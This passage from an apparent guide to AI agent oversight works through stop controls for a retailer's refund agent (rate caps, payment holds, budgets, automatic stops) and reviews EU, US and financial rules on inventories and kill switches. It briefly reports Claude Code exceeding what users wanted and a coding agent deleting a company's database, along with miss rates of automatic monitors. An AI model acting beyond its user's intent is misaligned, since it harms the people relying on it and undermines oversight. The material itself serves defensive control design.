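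People also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

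Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against routine approval in an interview with The Register, which The Next Web covers in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He said people asked to approve an agent's actions over and over do a good job at first, then "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually miss a real emergency. Amazon prefers to give each agent its own identity, limit its privileges, prohibit some destructive actions outright, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for what it does.

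Brandwine's argument is strongest for decisions that people make hundreds of times. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more correction, but the gap suggests that people do engage when the question is larger and comes up less often. Amazon itself has gone back to human review for some work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the company added senior engineers' reviews of AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, although Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools.

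Even critics of routine approval would keep it for some decisions. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares routine approval to the British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, but would still have a person review decisions that seriously affect an individual. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends letting routine actions run within preset limits and requiring approval only for the few that are irreversible or cross a boundary, such as opening regulated data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

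The retailer could therefore require approval only for refunds above $150. If one refund in a hundred is that large, a reviewer would see about seven an hour and need 11 minutes to check them. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the retailer can add a few fake refunds that the payment system will never pay and count how many the reviewers reject.

### Capping the rate

A person can stop the agent in time only if it pays at most 16 refunds a minute in the evening and 8 at night. One copy pays about six a minute, so the quickest way to get below the night limit is to allow only one copy. If every refund were false, that copy would pay out $7,440 before somebody stopped it. The payment system should also refuse more than eight refunds a minute, in case the copy runs faster than usual.

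If 12 requests arrived and six refunds went out each minute, a queue of 2,880 customers would build up over an eight-hour night. To clear it before the next night, the agent would have to pay 15 refunds a minute for the other 16 hours, which is barely under the evening limit. After Christmas, when more people return things, the queue would grow every day.

The period of the cap also matters. A limit of 480 refunds an hour averages 8 a minute, but at top speed the agent could use it all in four minutes and pay out $19,200. A cap on the number of refunds also depends on refunds staying near the average size. If every false refund were for $200, the night stop would work only up to a rate of 1.6 refunds a minute.

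### Holding payments and capping the total

With a delay, the agent works at its usual speed but the money leaves later. If the payment system held each refund for an hour, a stop that takes 31 minutes would be complete before the first false refund went out. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

Holding refunds for an hour helps only if a person or program checks them and finds the fault during that hour. If staff learn about false refunds from customers who have received them, the delay postpones the discovery by an hour too and gains nothing. The stop also has to freeze the held payments. Blocking the agent's key prevents new requests, but 720 refunds could already be waiting, and the payment system would send out $28,800 over the following hour.

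A cap on the total amount refunded works even if nobody notices a problem. The retailer could give the agent a budget of $10,000, after which the payment system refuses its requests until a person has checked five refunds and renewed the budget. At top speed, the agent would use up the budget in about two minutes. At the normal rate it would last 21 minutes, so staff would renew it 69 times a day. The five-refund check took four minutes in the drill, so the checks would take less than five hours a day in total. If the employee on call is asleep when the budget runs out, further refunds wait.

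That takes far less work than approving every refund, but with 69 nearly identical renewals a day, people could easily start approving them out of habit, as with the permission prompts. The check would also usually miss a slow fault, and the agent would get a new budget each time.

### Stopping automatically

An automatic stop is faster because nobody has to make phone calls first. A program monitors a measurement and blocks the agent's payment key when the measurement crosses a threshold.

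The retailer first has to decide what to measure. A threshold for refunds per minute would catch a sudden burst, but it would miss false refunds issued at the normal rate. To catch those, the program has to check whether the goods came back. Similarly, the SEC faulted Knight Capital for having no adequate control just before orders left for the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

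Making every payment wait for the warehouse would mean connecting the retailer's two systems. A program that only reads both, and makes the same searches as the employee on call, is a smaller job. It will raise some false alarms because the warehouse sometimes records returns late. Suppose that 2% of genuine refunds have no recorded return when the program looks, and that it checks refunds in batches of 20. At the normal rate there are 864 batches a day:

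| Unmatched refunds in a batch that stop the agent | False alarms | Chance that one batch stops the agent if a fifth of all refunds are unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About six a day | 79% |
| 4 | One every two days | 59% |
| 5 | One a month | 37% |
| 6 | Less than one a year | 20% |

Six false stops a day would soon lead staff to treat every stop as a mistake, so a threshold of five is more sensible. If a fifth of all refunds were unmatched, there would be a 75% chance of a stop within three batches, or five minutes.

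If the agent started issuing only false refunds, at most 24 would go out by the end of the batch that triggered the stop. That would happen if four came at the end of one batch, too few to reach the threshold, and a full batch of 20 followed. If the program takes another 30 seconds to search the records and block the key, the total loss is $1,200 at the normal rate and $3,360 at top speed. Both are well below $10,000, but false refunds of $200 each would cost $16,800 at top speed, so the retailer still needs a rate cap.

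The false-alarm figures rest on the assumption that late records are spread evenly, but one delayed lorry could leave dozens of returns unrecorded at once. Before letting the program block anything, the retailer should run it for a few weeks in a mode that only reports when it would have stopped the agent, and adjust the threshold.

A threshold of five will miss a slow fault. If one refund in a hundred is false, the batches will look almost normal. The program can find such a fault by checking every refund again a day later, when nearly all the late records should have arrived. This check would reveal about 173 false refunds from the first day, which would have cost about $6,900. That is still less than the loss the retailer will accept.

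Automatic checks that use an AI model to judge each action involve the same trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding a second, slower check of the actions flagged by the first reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because there were only 52 real cases. In the later experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A model is useful for questions of judgment, such as whether a user's request covers a deletion. When the question has a definite answer, such as whether a parcel came back, a simple rule is easier to test.

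The head of customer service should set the threshold, because she answers for the refunds and for any losses from a loose threshold. The engineer can enter it in the program, but both of them should have to approve any change, and nobody should raise the threshold during an incident. The refund agent must have no access to the program or its settings. If the program can't read the warehouse's records for more than a few minutes, it should block the key, because otherwise the agent would be running unmonitored.

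### What stock exchanges have learned

American stock exchanges introduced automatic stops, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after share prices fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, explains how they work. Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous closing value. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

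Finding those thresholds took several attempts. The first ones were set in points on the Dow Jones index, and the lower one, 250 points, was a 12% fall in 1988. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 a 350-point threshold halted trading after a fall of only 4.54%, and a second threshold closed the market early the same afternoon. Most people in the industry thought neither halt was justified. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%, which turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9% within minutes and then rebounded without triggering a halt.

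Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading that afternoon, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30pm and the plunge began at 2:32. The retailer could make both mistakes. A threshold of 20 unmatched refunds an hour would be too low once sales grew, which is a reason to count them per batch instead. An automatic stop that runs only in office hours would be off when people take longest to stop the agent.

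The current thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, when trading halted four times in ten days. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time. The futures exchange CME didn't receive the automatic signal, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement on an open conference call. Although they were trained and waiting for the announcement, they took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the delays across the four halts. The refund agent could pay out $4,800 in a minute at top speed.

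The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market, but its members had a stake in the system, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the halts. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments on EU exchanges. Prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. The paper also describes a milder control that, like the retailer's $200 limit, rejects any order above a set size while other trading continues.

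A circuit breaker can also change how people behave. China introduced one in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%, and it halted trading on the first day, possibly because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The working group found no sign of such a rush in the American halts. The refund agent won't rush to beat a threshold, but a fraudster who knows that five unmatched refunds in 20 will stop it can send requests more slowly. The retailer should therefore keep the threshold out of anything customers can read.

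South Korea's experience in 2026 shows the limits of a short pause. Its exchange can briefly restrict automated trading with a measure called a sidecar. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that the main market had 43 sidecars by late July, compared with 26 in the 2008 financial crisis, and that shares often kept falling until a full circuit breaker halted trading. A pause that ends by itself may help when investors need time to think, but a broken agent will still be broken when the pause ends.

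The full Korean circuit breaker has two features worth copying. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), trading halts only after the fall has lasted more than a minute, which filters out some false alarms, and resumes through a ten-minute single-price auction instead of all at once. A rule proposal that a US exchange filed with the SEC included two more good practices. It required the exchange to take part in every industry-wide test of the circuit breakers and to help write a report, with recommendations, after every halt.

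### What the named person still does

The stop authority field still needs an entry when the first stop is automatic. The consulting firm Bain points out that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, and that a kill switch is useless without signals for when to use it. The automatic stop prevents most of the loss, then gives the employee on call that signal.

The program should call the employee as soon as it blocks the key. The employee first confirms that payments have stopped, because the program could fail. Then they decide whether to stop anything else, because the program checks only refunds and the same fault could still be affecting the agent's emails or other agents. If the employee takes 31 minutes to do this at night, customers wait longer but the retailer loses no more money on refunds.

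The employee can also stop the agent before it reaches the threshold. A customer might report a problem that the program doesn't measure, such as an email containing somebody else's address. The program must act at the threshold, but a lower reading doesn't prove that the agent is working properly.

The head of customer service, or someone she has authorised, still decides whether to restart the agent, even after a suspected false alarm at three in the morning, so refunds may have to wait until one of them is awake. With one false alarm a month, the retailer can accept this delay. If false alarms become frequent, she should have the threshold or the warehouse's records fixed rather than automate the restart, which would also bring back a faulty agent.

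### Matching the control to the agent

The retailer can limit the agent to one copy tonight, because that only requires a settings change. The engineer then builds the comparison program and tests it with false refunds to accounts the retailer owns. Once the program works reliably, the agent can go back to 12 refunds a minute at night. The payment system should keep a cap of 16 a minute at all hours, so a sale or a backlog can't push the agent to 120.

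For other agents, the choice depends mainly on whether a tested human stop is fast enough and whether anyone can undo the harm:

| Speed | Can anyone undo the action? | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can stop it in time | Yes | A named person, and regular checks of a sample | Sorting customers' messages |
| A person can stop it in time | No | A named person, a rate cap that keeps the human stop fast enough, and approval for the largest actions | The refund agent in the evening |
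| Too fast for a person | Yes | An automatic stop, and a tested way to reverse a large batch | Updating product descriptions |
| Too fast for a person | No, but each action does little harm | A rate or total cap at once, then an automatic stop or a delay with checks; a named person confirms and widens the stop | The refund agent at night |
| One action can exceed the acceptable loss | No, and the action is rare | Remove the permission, or require approval every time | Deleting a live database |
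| One action can exceed the acceptable loss | No, and the action is too frequent for careful approval | Don't deploy the agent for this work | Sending large payments to new accounts all day |

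## What laws, supervisors and standards expect the record to show

The retailer filled in the refund agent's entry to limit its own losses, but an auditor, a regulator or a business customer may also ask to see it. The texts they might cite include binding laws, voluntary guidance and one bill. None of them requires an ordinary company to keep a register of all its agents, but several require or recommend things that are much easier to prove with such a register.

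### Which agents the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems. It divides those duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May, explain which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding even in their final form, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

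A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission says only the specific uses in Annex III count, so an AI system in a personnel department isn't automatically high-risk. A provider can exempt a system that has a listed use but does only narrow or preparatory work, unless the system profiles people.

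The refund agent falls outside both groups. Annex III does cover some decisions about money, such as credit scores for individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. It also covers public benefits, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* describes these as benefits that authorities grant, reduce or reclaim, and a shop refunding a customer is not an authority. Most agents that write code, pay suppliers or answer customers are outside for similar reasons. The programming agent that deleted PocketOS's database was probably outside too. Annex III sorts systems by purpose, regardless of how fast they act or how much money they can lose.

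Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk agent stays high-risk even if a person approves each decision, because human oversight is something the Act requires of high-risk systems. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the label either. If one agent collects job applications, a second scores them and a third sends the rejections, the draft would treat all three as one high-risk system. Someone reading three separate register entries could miss this, which is another reason to link the entries of agents that call each other.

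An agent can become high-risk without any change to its software. If the retailer started using a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, the European Commission warns. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider would then have to share technical documents and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A change to the purpose field should therefore prompt a legal check, and any such restriction in the contract should be recorded in the vendor field.

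The amendments also include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to assess. This listing doesn't make agents high-risk.

### What Articles 14, 26 and 49 require

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

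The article sets no time limit for the stop, so a button that took half an hour to halt the refund agent would still count as a stop button. But the Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, and a regulator could well object to a stop that always comes too late. The company has to work out for itself how fast the stop must be.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. An employer must also tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

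The article doesn't require a company to name these people in a register, but the assignment would be hard to prove without some record. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but the retailer's stop authority field shows who may stop the refund agent without asking and when they accepted the role.

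Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. A company using a vendor's platform may not control the logs, so it should settle in the contract who keeps them. Six months may be too short for disputes over old refunds.

The European Commission's *Article 49* sets up a different kind of register. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, including systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that private deployers do not have to.

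The database wouldn't help much during an incident, because the fields listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* don't include who can stop the system or how quickly it acts. Providers give their contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, the countries where it is available, and usually the instructions for use. Public authorities add their own contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of their impact assessments. The omission is understandable in a public database about products, because the provider can't know who will be on call at each customer.

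### When the EU duties start

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, a law amending the Act entered into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the date as 27 July, so any guide written before then is likely to have the wrong deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The main dates are now:

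| Duty | Which systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | All AI systems | 2 February 2025; softer wording since July 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 14 and 26) | High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
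| The same duties | High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties, for systems already in use | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

It is less clear when the registration duty starts to apply. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. On a literal reading, the duty has applied since August 2026. However, a system counts as high-risk only under Article 6, which is in Section 1 and therefore postponed, so there may be little to register before December 2027. Relying on that argument without legal advice would be risky for a provider with an Annex III system.

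High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. This matters for agents because vendors change them often. A company claiming the exemption will need to show when the agent entered service and what has changed since. A register that keeps old values with their dates can supply much of this evidence.

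Two of the duties in the table already affect the refund agent if the retailer operates in the EU. The lesson for everyone on the rota helps the retailer meet Article 4, which no longer requires companies to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 50 matters because the agent writes to customers, and the law firm Cobalt notes that the article's transparency duties kept their August 2026 date. The agent's provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, but the retailer should check that the emails say so.

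EU data protection law also applies, whatever the agent's risk class. Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies, with some exceptions for smaller ones, to keep a record of why they process personal data, what kinds they process and who receives it. That record needn't mention an agent, but the register's purpose, vendor and access scope fields contain much of the information required.

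### Trading algorithms came first

Financial regulators have much longer experience with software that acts faster than people. An EU regulation, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

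RTS 6 comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a stop authority field. A firm's compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with the people who do. On speed, monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a firm must limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches itself off. The system then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The refund agent's suggested $10,000 budget works in much the same way.

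The list of algorithms comes from another regulator, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. In its 2018 supervisory statement SS5/18, the regulator said it expected the firms it covers to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms. A supervisory statement isn't law, but a bank that ignores one will have to explain itself to its supervisors.

Together, these two texts cover much of what an agent register does, and they show that regulators can require private companies to have both a list and a working stop. Trading is an easier case than AI agents, though, because orders have a standard form and a venue can cancel unfilled ones. An agent may send emails, payments and requests to other agents through systems that share no cancel command. Like the retailer's key block, the kill function also can't reverse completed actions, such as the trades that caused Knight Capital's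 losses.

### American bank guidance that leaves agents out

US banks have long kept inventories of their models, partly because guidance from 2011 told them to. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not extend the inventory to agents, because it treats generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance".

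The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A credit-scoring model would normally be covered, and presumably still would be if an agent used its scores. A bank could then have thorough records for the model and none for the agent that acts on its scores.

The guidance creates no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, but such a request doesn't require banks to keep a list.

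Banks should record their agents despite the exclusion. The agencies left agents out because the technology is changing quickly, which doesn't mean it is safe. If an agent pays the wrong people, the bank loses the money whichever guidance applies.

### Voluntary standards and frameworks

The most direct request for an inventory is in a voluntary text, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. One of the outcomes it lists for organisations to aim for, GOVERN 1.6, is that the organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and gives that work resources according to its risk priorities. NIST's playbook for the framework suggests that an inventory might include incident response plans and contact details for the people involved, which would help an employee dealing with a fault at night.

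MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't behaving as intended, and for people to know who is responsible for using them. GOVERN 1.6 doesn't mention stopping a system, so a company that cites only that outcome could have a complete list of agents and no way to halt them.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews that control how an organisation uses it. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard. The standard's controls cover assigning roles, documenting the data, tools and computing resources that AI systems use, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. The certificate therefore shows that a company has a working process, but not that anyone can stop a particular agent in time.

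Singapore's IMDA framework, which is also voluntary, was written specifically for AI agents. It recommends limiting what agents can do and access, dividing responsibility clearly among people inside and outside the organisation, and choosing the points at which a person must approve an action. These recommendations match the register's access scope, people and autonomy fields fairly closely.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, sets a more useful test for the stop authority field. In a 2026 text, it says effective oversight requires the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The refund agent's entry covers all three, with the key block, the written permission and the promise not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith. The Board can't bind companies directly, but its members include the authorities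 that write and enforce financial rules.

Voluntary standards and frameworks can also become binding through contracts. If a large customer's contract requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification or alignment with the NIST framework, the supplier has to comply or risk losing the business. The register should record these requirements in the entry for each agent they affect.

### A government kill switch

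The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would give the government the power to have AI systems shut down, which is different from a company stopping its own agents. The bill places no duty on anyone unless it becomes law, so a company shouldn't list it among the rules its register satisfies.

The name is easily confused with the controls that companies use on their own agents. The retailer already has the right to switch off its own software, so it needs no new law to stop the refund agent. Officials would have to learn of a problem, decide that it justified using their power, and send an order to the right company. That process might make sense for a danger that a company can't or won't deal with, but it would be far too slow for the refund agent.

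A government order would also depend on the company's own controls, because somebody at the retailer would still have to carry it out.

### The refund agent's completed entry

The entry below shortens the fields that have tables of their own. The last column shows whether any of these laws requires the retailer to record the information. We assume the retailer sells to customers in the EU and is not exempt from the GDPR's record-keeping rule.

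| Field | Refund agent | Duty or guidance it helps to meet | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | AG-0147, plus the platform's own ID | NIST GOVERN 1.6 | No |
| Name | Refund Agent, also known as Returns Bot | NIST GOVERN 1.6 | No |
| Purpose and users | Pays refunds to customers who have returned goods; customer service staff send it cases | GDPR Article 30; the check on whether the agent is high-risk | Purpose only |
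| Status | Active | NIST GOVERN 1.6 | No |
| Agent version | Version 7, changed on 20 November | Proof of design changes, if the agent ever became high-risk | No |
| Model and version | The model company's model; version unknown, asked the platform vendor on 3 December | ISO/IEC 42001, on documenting resources | No |
| Vendors | Platform vendor and model company, with emergency contacts | GDPR Article 30; ISO/IEC 42001, on suppliers | Only as recipients of personal data |
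| Deployer | The analyst who set it up, now in another team | None that asks for this person | No |
| Business owner | Head of customer service | ISO/IEC 42001, on roles; Singapore's framework | No |
| Technical maintainer | The engineer who looks after it | ISO/IEC 42001, on roles | No |
| Autonomy setting | Pays without a person's approval | Singapore's framework | No |
| Access scope | Reads orders; pays up to $200 a refund; emails the address on the order; can ask AG-0092 to change a bank account if the customer confirms | GDPR Article 30; Singapore's framework | Types of personal data and recipients only |
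| Stop authority | The engineer in office hours, the employee on call at other times, with deputies; block the payment key first; last drill 4 December | NIST MANAGE 2.4; the Financial Stability Board's test; AI Act Article 26, if the agent were high-risk | No |
| Decision velocity | Normally 12 refunds a minute, at most 120; one copy only at night, about 6 a minute, until the automatic stop works; a person is in time up to 16 a minute in the evening and 8 at night | None for this agent; RTS 6 limits the speed of trading algorithms | No |

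The law requires the retailer to record part of the purpose, vendors and access scope fields. It doesn't require the other eleven fields, including stop authority and decision velocity, the two that matter most on a Saturday evening. If the agent were high-risk, the retailer would have to assign people to oversee it from December 2027, and the stop authority field would be the natural place to show that it had. Even then, no article would require the retailer to record how fast the agent pays or how long a stop takes.
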